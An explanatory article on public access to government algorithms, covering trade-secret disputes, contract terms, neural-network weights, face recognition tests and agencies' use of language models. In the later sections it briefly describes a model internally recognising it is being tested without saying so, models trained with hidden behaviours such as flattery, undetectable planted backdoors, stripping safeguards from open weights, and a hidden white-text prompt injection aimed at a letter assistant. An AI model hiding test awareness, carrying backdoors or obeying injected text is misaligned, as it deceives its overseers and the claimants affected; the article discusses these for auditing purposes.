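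The five other programs are good evidence, since separate programmers are unlikely to have made the same mistake. They are much weaker evidence about the next case, where the mixture may be one that only TrueAllele gets wrong. The court also decided a narrower question than the New Jersey court did. It asked what the government must show before a jury may hear the evidence, and did not hold that a trade secret outweighs a defendant's need for information. The corporate law firm Reed Smith's comment, *Third Circuit Upholds Rule 702 Admissibility of Probabilistic Genotype Evidence*, welcomed most of the ruling but noted that a protective order could have met the company's concerns.

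Anderson's lawyers had hired one of the experts who read the code in the Ellis case. He didn't tell the court about any specific flaw from that review, and Bove took this as a sign that the demand for the code was speculative. The expert may have found nothing serious, but the order in the Ellis case restricted what he could say, and Anderson's lawyers never asked the judge in that case to relax it. Ellis pleaded guilty, so no court weighed the findings. Experts have read at least part of TrueAllele's code, but the public doesn't know what they think of it. For this reason, *The First Amendment Case for Public Access to Secret Algorithms* argues that the public, as well as the accused, should have access to programs used as evidence.

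### Keeping the secret and dropping the program

A judge in Houston found a way to protect both the trade secret and the people affected by it. The school district used a score called EVAAS, bought from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept the code secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. Correcting one teacher's score meant running the whole analysis again, which could change everyone else's.

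In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial. He reasoned that if a public body makes important decisions with an algorithm that people have no fair way to challenge, a court should overturn the policy rather than make a company such as SAS reveal its trade secret. The district settled that October. It agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal fees.

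Under the ruling, a trade secret stops other people from taking the information but does not entitle its owner to a government customer. Suppliers tend to conflate the two. However, turning down a closed program is practical only if the agency can manage without it. A school district can assess teachers by watching them teach, but a prosecutor may have no other way to interpret a mixed DNA sample.

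In 2019 Idaho passed a law limiting trade secret claims over the scores that judges use before trial. The records used to build and validate a scoring tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants may see all the calculations and data behind their own score, and neither the builder nor the user of the tool may invoke a trade secret to block a request for evidence in a criminal case. A company that wants to keep its formula secret can still sell it elsewhere. But the law covers only pretrial scores, so it would not have helped someone in Pickett's position.

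Under European law, a judge or regulator examines the trade secret and decides what must be disclosed. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. European data protection law entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in terms she can understand, which of her data it used and how. It could, for instance, tell her how different data would have changed the result.

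If the company thinks that explaining its decision would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the claimant's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy case by case. The court also said that a member state can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did. The ruling concerned a private company, but the same right to an explanation applies when a public body makes such a decision. The court said that merely handing over a complex formula would not satisfy that right. A claimant could use the ruling to find out why a score was high, but it would not give the public access to the code.

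### What do agencies hand over when people ask?

Court cases cover only the disputes that someone can afford to bring, so the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how agencies respond to ordinary requests. They sent 42 public records requests to agencies in 23 states, asking about six predictive tools. *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*, a Wired article, reports that of 16 courts that used the PSA, the pretrial score, five sent at least some documents. Four of those five said their agreement with the Arnold Foundation prevented them from discussing the tool. The professors also asked 11 police forces about PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crimes will happen. Three replied, and none disclosed PredPol's algorithm or how the company had tested it.

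The PSA replies are odd because the foundation had published the formula itself. The agreement stopped the courts from explaining how they used a tool whose workings were public. The foundation said it had originally wanted to keep governments and rivals from copying the tool without permission, but no longer required confidentiality.

Many other agencies said they had no relevant records, which trade secrets can't explain. Either they had never written down why they chose a tool and how they used it, or they had not looked. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was able to supply a report on how its child welfare score was developed and tested because it had commissioned the score itself.

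Governments have since tried asking suppliers directly. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, publishes a 23-question form about AI products that suppliers fill in for prospective buyers. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 suppliers and officials. Many forms had a clear description of the product's purpose, but 21 contained no performance results and 22 had little or no information about the training data. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

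Suppliers told the researchers that anything they wrote could reach a competitor through a public records request. One said of its methods, "that's our edge". This may explain why they left out prompts and design choices, but it is a poor reason for omitting error rates, which would teach a competitor little about how to build the product. Some companies also couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model and had never seen its training data. Others treated the form as an advertisement, understandably, since the coalition posts completed forms in a searchable list for buyers.

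### Which terms should an agency settle before it buys?

An agency has the most power over a supplier before signing a contract. Afterwards, the agency may depend on the program, and a court will ask what the contract allows. The contract terms below are in rough order of cost.

| Term | What it settles | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No confidentiality about the purchase or use | The agency can publish the contract, its instructions to staff and its reasons for buying | Almost nothing |
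| The agency may test the product and publish the results | The public can see error rates, including those for different groups | Staff time and test data; some suppliers may not bid |
| The supplier keeps a copy of every version used, with its change log | A court can examine the version that produced a disputed result | Storage, and perhaps a fee to an independent holder |
| Auditors, courts and defence experts get a working copy under a standard protective order | Nobody has to negotiate access during a trial | Some support from the supplier, and a small risk of leaks |
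| The agency may publish the code and weights | Anyone can inspect them | A higher price if the supplier expects to lose other sales |

Illinois has used a version of the first term. Under its contracts for a tool intended to predict which children may be injured or killed, information about the contracts is public unless the law forbids it. With the second and third terms, several of the questions in the DNA cases would have been answered without revealing any code. Pickett spent more than a year trying to obtain what the fourth term would provide, but his lawyers and Cybergenetics could never agree on the conditions.

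The last term can be expensive for a single buyer. In the earlier example, an agency that insisted on publication might have to pay most of the $4 million itself, because the supplier could no longer count on the other 19 customers. If all 20 agencies ordered the program together, each could pay the same $200,000 as before, and the supplier would recover its costs even though the code was public. The supplier would probably want a somewhat higher price, because it would give up the chance of further sales. The agencies would also have to agree on what they needed, which is often harder than finding the money.

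A supplier that builds on someone else's model can't promise access to parts it doesn't control. The agency can at least require the supplier to name the model and version and to disclose everything it added. If a supplier refuses even to let error rates be published, the agency should look for another supplier before using the product to decide anything important about people.

Existing contracts are slower to change, even when nobody objects. The Arnold Foundation said it was happy to remove its confidentiality clause from any agreement, but the clause was still in the San Francisco court's agreement when Wired asked the court about it.

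## What can anyone learn from the weights of a neural network?

A supplier that lets an agency publish a model's weights gives up much of what it sells, so the agency should know what the public would get in return. Unlike a short formula, which people can read, a neural network is an enormous file of numbers that they can run and test but cannot read from start to finish.

### Why nobody can read the numbers one by one

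In the housing office's review score, living alone adds 0.8 to z, whatever else is true of the claimant. The French family benefits score takes longer to work through, but a patient reader can do it, as they can with the simple scores that some American judges use.

Suppose the office replaces its score with a tiny neural network. It has two neurons, units that add up weighted inputs and pass the total on if it is above zero:

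A = max(0, 2 × changes + alone − 2)

B = max(0, 2 × changes + alone − 4)

z = −4 + 1.5 × A − 3 × B

Here "changes" is the number of times the claimant's income changed in the past year, and "alone" is 1 if the claimant lives alone and 0 otherwise. The network converts z to an estimated chance of an incorrect claim in the same way as the old score.

| Changes of income | Lives with others | Lives alone |
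|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 27% | 8% |

Living alone has a weight of 1 in both neurons, but it has no effect on the estimate for someone with a steady income, raises it for someone with one change, and lowers it for someone with two. No single weight shows this, because the effect depends on which neurons are active and how the next layer combines their outputs.

A reader could work out on paper what the tiny network does from its nine numbers. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model with open weights, has about 32 billion numbers. Reading them at one per second without a break would take about a thousand years, and the reader would know no more about how the model treats people who live alone. By contrast, running the tiny network six times is enough to fill in the whole table.

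### What someone with the file can do

Anyone who has the weights and a program to run them can test the model as often as they like. They can change one fact in the input at a time, as reporters did with Rotterdam's model. If the supplier offers only online access, it can charge for each query, limit how many an auditor makes and see what the auditor is looking for.

An auditor who has the file can also run tests that an ordinary connection to the model doesn't allow. They can record the value of every neuron while the model handles a claimant's letter, change some of those values partway through and see whether the result changes. They can retrain the model to find out what it is capable of.

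Auditors who have the file can also confirm which model they tested. If two auditors get different results, they can compare the fingerprints of their files, as election officials do with voting software. If the fingerprints match, the difference must come from the tests or the settings. If the auditors could only use the model remotely, the supplier might have changed it between the two audits without telling anyone.

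This freedom is more useful to some people than to others. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-32B takes up 64 gigabytes, more memory than most home computers have. A claimant is unlikely to run it, but a newspaper or university could rent a suitable machine for a few days.

### How much of a network can researchers explain?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. They once hoped to do this one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers instead began training a second model to break the network's activity into simpler parts.

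In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimated that roughly 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An automated study at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job grows during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

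The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis and its audits as preliminary, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as compact an account of a model's computation as the parts extracted by a second model. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases.

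These results would help someone inspecting the housing office's letter assistant, though perhaps not much. Suppose the inspector finds a neuron that is active whenever a letter mentions living alone. This shows that the network detects the fact, but not that the fact affects the summary. Many other neurons may contribute to the same sentence in the summary. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

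The number of neurons also makes a model hard to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model needs active for each word, or piece of a word, to prevent its predictions from getting noticeably worse. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Even if every neuron had an accurate one-line label, an explanation of a single word from the largest model would fill more than 5,000 pages. The largest model has far more neurons in total, though it uses a smaller share of them (21.5%, compared with 37.9%), which fits Cammarata's view that its parts are fairly tidy.

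Lindsey reported on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and the company needed help with misbehaviour in its present models. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither decision refutes Cammarata, since a researcher may know what most neurons do and still be unable to explain why the whole network gave a particular answer.

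Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary language has been more successful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains two models together. One describes the activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. A more accurate reconstruction requires a more informative description. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

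An agency testing a model would want to know whether the model recognises the test, because a model that does may behave differently in real use. But the tool's training rewards descriptions for helping with reconstruction, not directly for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind now support Anthropic's monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An agency that approved a model based only on such a description would be relying on the tool more than Anthropic does.

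### What do outside tests miss?

An auditor who can't look inside a model can still send it queries and study the answers. Casper and colleagues give several reasons why this can mislead. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately, so a filter that removes offensive answers may hide a model that still produces them. If the agency later changes the filter, the old test results no longer apply.

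Outside testing is even harder when the system reads text. An auditor can change "female" to "male" in a table of claimants and leave everything else alone, but a letter may still suggest the writer's sex through their job, hobbies or phrasing after the auditor has changed every "she" to "he".

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, deal with this by changing the concept inside the model. As a language model reads a text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers compare the activity for texts that the model associates with women and with men, and find the direction in which the two differ. They then take the activity for, say, a loan application, remove the part that lies along this direction and add back a chosen amount:

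new activity = (activity − part along the direction) + λ × direction

If the activity were only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the first happened to represent sex, the auditor would remove the 3 and get (0, 4). With λ set to 1 and then to −1, the activity becomes (1, 4) and (−1, 4). The auditor runs the rest of the network on each version. If the applicant's credit rating changes, it depends on the concept the auditor changed. (Real activity has thousands of numbers, and the direction usually runs through many of them.)

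Cyberey and colleagues tried this method on simulated court cases, credit ratings, college admissions and medical diagnoses. It consistently showed that the models relied on protected traits, even where standard outside tests showed little or no bias. When they changed the texts in a different way, outside testing found the bias too. A well-designed outside test could therefore have caught it, but access to the weights showed that there was bias to look for.

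The method assumes that a direction stands for one concept, which is not always true. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, made a single direction steer a model towards four unrelated tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. An auditor who thinks they have changed only the model's representation of an applicant's sex might have changed something else too. Cyberey's team checked for this and found that their changes had little effect on other relevant facts. Still, an auditor should confirm a result with evidence from outside the model before accusing an agency of discrimination.

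Tools that examine a model's internals do not always work better than tools that don't. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent tried to discover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into language models, such as a tendency to flatter. It succeeded most often with tools that did not examine the models' internals. Tools that used internal activity raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on a set of models that had learned the behaviours from documents, but made little difference on a set that had learned them from sample conversations.

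Queries alone may be enough to audit a model with a short list of inputs. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes how a language model with a calculator audited medical prediction networks without seeing their weights. The language model chose a typical patient for comparison, searched for inputs that gave unexpected results, measured the effects and wrote a report. A few lines of code did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. The language model also described the networks' random quirks as faithfully as the patterns the researchers had planted, so someone still had to decide which findings mattered.

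An agency can check such an auditor before trusting it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the researchers added known flaws to some models and left others alone, without telling the auditor which was which. The housing office could do the same by secretly adding a flaw, such as a penalty for claimants over 60, to a copy of its score.

Access to the weights helps most when an agency has adapted a public model, because an auditor can then compare the adapted version with the original, neuron by neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that such comparisons help an auditor discover behaviours that retraining has added. The public needs access only to the auditor's findings.

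No method protects an agency from every dishonest supplier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some training methods let a supplier plant a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection can find, even with the weights and the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that triggers planted only through the labels of poisoned data are not this secure. Publishing the weights would therefore not prove that a network has no hidden trigger. If the stakes are high enough, the agency can control the training, including the random numbers used in it.

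### What publishing the weights can cost

An agency cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, though it can withdraw a report or replace a program. It should therefore be more cautious about publishing weights than about publishing test results.

**Personal data.** The French family benefits score contains too few numbers to store anyone's file, but a large network can memorise individual records. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, an early language model, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. They did this by querying the model, so keeping the weights private does not remove the danger. It does reduce it, because someone who has the weights can search for as long as they like without being noticed.

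A risk score can also reveal personal information from the training data. Suppose a network gives a 97% chance of fraud for someone with a neighbour's exact birth date, rent and income, but only 30% if the birth date is a day later. The training data probably included the neighbour's file, marked as fraud. Rounding the inputs before training would make such inferences harder, as would a training method that limits how much any one file can affect the weights, though either may make the scores less accurate.

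**Safeguards.** A company can train a language model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check its answers. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it on examples in which it complies. This is no reason to keep the weights secret if the agency uses an unaltered open model, because people can already download it. The case for secrecy is stronger if the agency has trained the model on something sensitive, such as weak points in the electricity grid.

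Making the model forget that material before publication may not work. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Their tests did not involve personal records, but an agency that promised to delete someone's file from a published model might have the same problem.

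**Evasion.** A smuggler trying to fool a customs scanner normally risks a suitcase on each attempt. If customs published the network that reads its X-ray images, the smuggler could test thousands of simulated suitcases at home. The weights also let a computer calculate how each small change to an image would alter the result, and use that to find an image that passes. Casper and colleagues recommend such attacks to auditors because they find failures more reliably and efficiently than queries do, and smugglers would gain the same advantage.

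Secrecy does not stop every attack of this kind. Someone can build a similar network and find an image that fools it, and the same image may fool the real one. But they would have to try it on the real scanner to find out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that overly broad access can help people exploit a system. Customs could instead let an auditor run these attacks on the agency's own computers and publish how many forbidden objects the network missed.

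### Why face recognition calls for published tests

A face recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers. A program then calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person. Police use these programs to search a database for someone caught on camera.

If a police force published the weights of its face recognition network, a reader could confirm that it works on photographs of their friends, but could not learn how often it mistakes one stranger for another. Measuring a rare mistake takes a very large number of correctly named photographs. Few people outside government have such a collection, and many people would object to their having one. Publishing the weights would also give everyone a tool for identifying people in the street, although similar tools are already available.

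The American standards institute NIST does have the photographs, and runs an ongoing programme called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers send NIST a working program without its source code. NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the results with the developer's name. NIST tests whether a program can confirm that two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate, and whether it can find someone in a database.

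| Error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| False match rate | Among pairs of photographs of different people, the share the program accepts as the same person |
| False non-match rate | Among pairs of photographs of the same person, the share the program rejects |
| False positive identification rate | Among searches for people who are not in the database, the share that return someone above the threshold |
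| False negative identification rate | Among searches for people who are in the database, the share that fail to return the right person above the threshold |

The false match rate can sound much safer than it is. If a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100 million, and each comparison is independent, the chance that a search of N photographs returns at least one wrong person is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)ᴺ

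This is about 1% for a database of one million people and almost 10% for ten million. The real increase may be smaller because some programs adjust their scores for the size of the database. But a police force that adds driving licence photographs to its own records should expect more wrong matches unless it raises the threshold.

Suppose a police force makes 1,000 searches a year, and the culprit is in the database in 600 of them but not in the other 400. The force can set a strict threshold or a loose one, or have the program return the 20 most similar people every time, however poor the resemblance. Suppose also that, with either threshold, a wrong match brings up one innocent person and is equally likely whether or not the culprit is in the database. The error rates below are invented.

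| Setting | Wrong matches | Culprits missed | Culprits returned | Innocent people returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 0.3% of searches | 20% | 480 | 3 |
| Loose threshold | 10% of searches | 8% | 552 | 100 |
| Always the top 20 | Every search | 5% | 570 | 19,430 |

The network and its weights are the same in every row. By always asking for 20 people, the force finds 90 more culprits than with the strict threshold, but its officers also look at more than 19,000 additional innocent people, some of whom may be counted more than once. Most will never know, because an officer will dismiss them at a glance. But the program picks out people who resemble the culprit, so an officer or a witness may also mistake one of them for the culprit. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed, after a search linked blurred shop footage to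 his old driving licence photograph. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone.

Published tests can also show which groups are wrongly matched most often. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 face recognition programs and found that many wrongly matched pairs of photographs of Asian and Black people 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white people. Nobody could have found these differences by reading the weights. Some of the most accurate search programs showed no measurable difference, so a police force could avoid much of the problem by choosing one of these. If a program's false positive identification rate is 0.3% for one group and 3% for another, 200 searches in each group for culprits who aren't in the database will produce wrong matches in about one search for the first group and six for the second.

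Residents can't learn everything about their own police force's searches from NIST's results, because pictures from shop cameras are worse than the photographs police take of suspects, and each force chooses its own database and threshold. Residents would learn more if the force also published those choices, the number of searches it made and the number that led to the arrest of the wrong person. The program the force bought may also differ from the version the developer sent to NIST. If NIST published a digital fingerprint of each program it tested, the force could check that it had the same one without the developer having to release the weights.

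## What should be disclosed when an agency uses a commercial language model?

NIST can test face recognition programs because developers send it copies, but an agency that rents a language model usually has no copy. It sends text, such as a letter to be summarized, to the supplier's computers and gets the result back, so it can't publish the model's weights or let anyone examine them. The agency still has the instructions it wrote, the documents it supplied, its test results and a record of what staff did with the output. Reporters who obtained some of this material from an American agency found serious faults without examining the model itself.

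### What do agencies use language models for?

American federal agencies more than doubled their reported uses of AI in a year, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Government Executive (2026) reports that agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans and pays their benefits. The VA's list includes summaries of clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres.

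AI summaries are also common in Britain. Since April 2026, every asylum caseworker at the Home Office, the interior ministry, has had a tool that summarises applicants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a similar tool at the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. About 16 staff there sort some 1,200 referrals a month, and the tool attaches a summary to each file that arrives through the online portal.

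Other agencies use models to write. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that a presenter had told staff Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Britain's Department for Business and Trade uses a model to tell businesses how a grant or loan might help them, based on their location, sector, age and revenue.

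An official who relies on a summary can't weigh a fact that it leaves out, even if that official makes the final decision. Officials usually stress that a person still decides. Norris (2026), then the minister responsible for asylum, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to parliament, that caseworkers can't use the summary tool to decide a claim, which is a fair description of the procedure.

### What reporters read in the VA's instructions

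In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk. He started work on 17 March and had a first version of a program to review the VA's contracts the next day. The program sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as its number and value, and then to judge whether the VA could cancel it. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", Lavingia's term for those that could be cancelled.

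ProPublica obtained the code, the instructions and the flagged contracts, and showed them to half a dozen experts. In June 2025 it published long extracts from the instructions with the experts' comments. Lavingia had put a version of the program online in late March, but the VA had not disclosed how large a role AI played in choosing which contracts to cut, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

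| Fault | Where it was visible |
|---|---|
| The model saw only the first 10,000 characters of each contract | Code |
| Nobody told it what "core medical/benefits" meant, or what counted as a diversity programme | Instructions |
| It had to judge whether prices were reasonable without knowing what the government normally pays | Instructions |
| It had to find each contract's value, which public databases already listed | Instructions, for a reader who knew the databases |
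| It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 | Output |
| It flagged maintenance of the ceiling lifts that move patients, after finding no details of the contract | Output and the contract itself |

The first fault, giving the model only the opening pages of each contract, was probably the worst. Those pages contain little more than a summary, so the model often had to guess what the work was for. The experts pointed out that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

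A reader of the instructions could have predicted the effects of their vague wording. They exempted contracts that directly supported patient care, and nearly every justification the model gave included some form of that phrase. The model flagged internet services for VA offices because they were "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. Lavingia and his colleagues had revised the instructions after seeing earlier mistakes, but ProPublica found that these clarifications dealt only with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Someone reading the instructions could therefore see that staff had pushed the tool to flag more contracts.

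The public could not see how much harm the tool did. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all. Lavingia said that nobody terminated a contract without human review and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. The VA described several rounds of checks by its own experts, but employees told ProPublica they couldn't find out who made the final decisions. If the VA had published how many flags its staff rejected, and why, the public could have judged whether the review worked. Two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported.

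The case also offers some evidence on whether contractors can game a system once its rules are public. After Lavingia published the code, contractors wrote to him, some to find out why they had lost a contract and others to avoid losing one. A company that knew the rules could put the words "direct patient care" on its first page. But this would work only because the model didn't receive the later pages, and the VA could have prevented it by supplying the whole contract.

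A harder problem is that a language model may follow instructions hidden in a document it reads. A claimant could add a line in white text telling the housing office's letter assistant to leave out a change of income. Knowing the office's own instructions to the model would help the claimant word that line, but anyone can try this without seeing them. The office needs to search incoming letters for hidden text either way, and it can keep the details of that search secret while publishing the rest.

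### What can an agency publish without the weights?

| Item | For everyone | For the person concerned or an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full text, with the date of each change | Details of the search for hidden text (auditor only) |
| Documents supplied | Titles and dates of the policy guidance that the model consults | The person's own letters and forms |
| Model | The supplier, the exact version and the settings | Any confidential documents from the supplier (auditor only) |
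| Tests | Error rates, the number of cases and the marking rules | The test cases (auditor only), so that the supplier can't train on them |
| Human review | How often staff corrected or overruled the output | Who reviewed the case and what they changed |
| Logs | Totals | The output in that case, and what the official did next |

American procurement rules could help agencies obtain much of this. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, proposed a standard contract clause. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government ownership of every prompt and instruction it submits, as well as the model's output. That would make it hard for a supplier to claim the agency's instructions as its own trade secret.

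However, suppliers add their own instructions. A White House budget office memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), lets agencies ask for these instructions, the results of bias tests and any changes a reseller has made. Under the memorandum, agencies must at least ask for the documents that developers usually write about a model's training, risks and test scores, and should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

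All this information goes only to the agency. The March draft barred the government from disclosing a supplier's confidential documents unless the law required it. GSA revised the clause in June, and according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), suppliers may now also leave trade secrets out of the documents. But the new version extends the duties to developers who have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). This matters because agencies often buy a model through a reseller, who may know little about it.

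The British asylum tool shows why agencies should publish their marking rules with their error rates. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in the 2024 pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Since the tool's general release, specialists have checked 203 summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45, or 22%, failed. The figures do not account for the other 19.

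The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the tool got worse. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to reject a summary. The new marking form includes a score for whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score there can't make the summary fail. A summary fails only if it is factually inconsistent or doesn't help the reader get to know the case. The 22% could therefore understate the problems with the summaries.

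Illingworth estimates from the monthly caseload that the specialists checked about three summaries in a thousand, but as with ballots, the number checked matters more than the share. If the Home Office drew the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The sample is too small to show whether the tool does worse for, say, Eritreans than for Iranians.

It is also unclear how closely caseworkers read the original transcripts. In the pilot, the tool cut the time they spent reviewing a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Ministers say caseworkers still read every document, which could be true if summaries help people read faster, as some users suggested. Illingworth gives a simpler explanation, that caseworkers save time to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. A log of whether each caseworker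 opened the transcript, and for how long, would help settle this.

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, says the Home Office refused to release the tool's instructions and does not tell applicants about the summaries of their interviews. Applicants may correct the interview record but never see the summary that the caseworker reads. Showing it to them would take little effort, and they are the people most likely to notice what is missing.

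### What happens when the supplier changes the model?

Suppose the housing office tests its letter assistant in January and finds that 40 of 1,000 summaries omit an important fact. In March the supplier replaces the model with one that writes more concisely but omits such facts twice as often. The office's staff still see the same name on the screen, and its website still lists an error rate of 4%, although the rate is now 8%.

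The office could detect the change by repeating its test on enough letters. With 100 letters, it would expect four bad summaries from the old model and eight from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, it would expect 40 and 80, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Marking 1,000 summaries would take staff 250 hours if each took 15 minutes.

Suppliers often sell a model under both a general name, which refers to the newest version, and a dated name, which refers to a single version until the supplier retires it. An agency that wants its test results to stay valid should buy the dated version and publish the date. Open Rights Group identifies the model behind the asylum tool as GPT-4o, but OpenAI released several versions under that name, so outsiders can't tell whether the pilot tested the version now in use.

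The contract also has to specify what happens when the supplier retires a version. Under GSA's March draft, a supplier would have to make a reasonable effort to offer the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major change, or 15 before a minor one. Two people could mark the housing office's 1,000 summaries in 30 days, but that is too short to repeat anything like the asylum pilot, which had two phases of eight weeks each. The draft would also require suppliers to report a change that made the output more biased or weakened safeguards, but it would give them seven days after discovering the change to do so, and officials might already have used the new output by then.

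The same version of a model can produce a different summary if the agency or supplier changes its instructions, tightens a filter or updates a policy document. Each log entry should therefore record the version of every part of the system, so that someone who appeals a year later can find out what produced the text in their file.

An agency also has to rely on the supplier to say which version of the model is running, because it has no file whose fingerprint it could check. It can send the same few letters every day and look for a sudden change in the answers, though some variation is normal even when the model stays the same. GSA's draft would allow a stronger check by giving the government the right to run its own automated tests at any time on the system that officials use.

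The VA program made some of its mistakes because it relied on an old model, and an agency that never upgrades will keep making errors that a newer version would avoid. Agencies should change versions on a planned date, after a test, and publish the old and new results together.

### Should agencies buy only models with open weights?

An agency that downloads a model's weights can keep the same version indefinitely and prove which one it is using with a fingerprint of the file. Outsiders can run the same file. The DBS tool already uses an open model, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, so a university could test that model on invented referrals without asking OpenAI or the DBS. To reproduce the tool, the university would also need the agency's instructions to the model and its method of choosing passages from a long file. Illingworth points out that the tool's automatic checks test whether a summary matches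 the passages the model received, but not whether those were the right passages.

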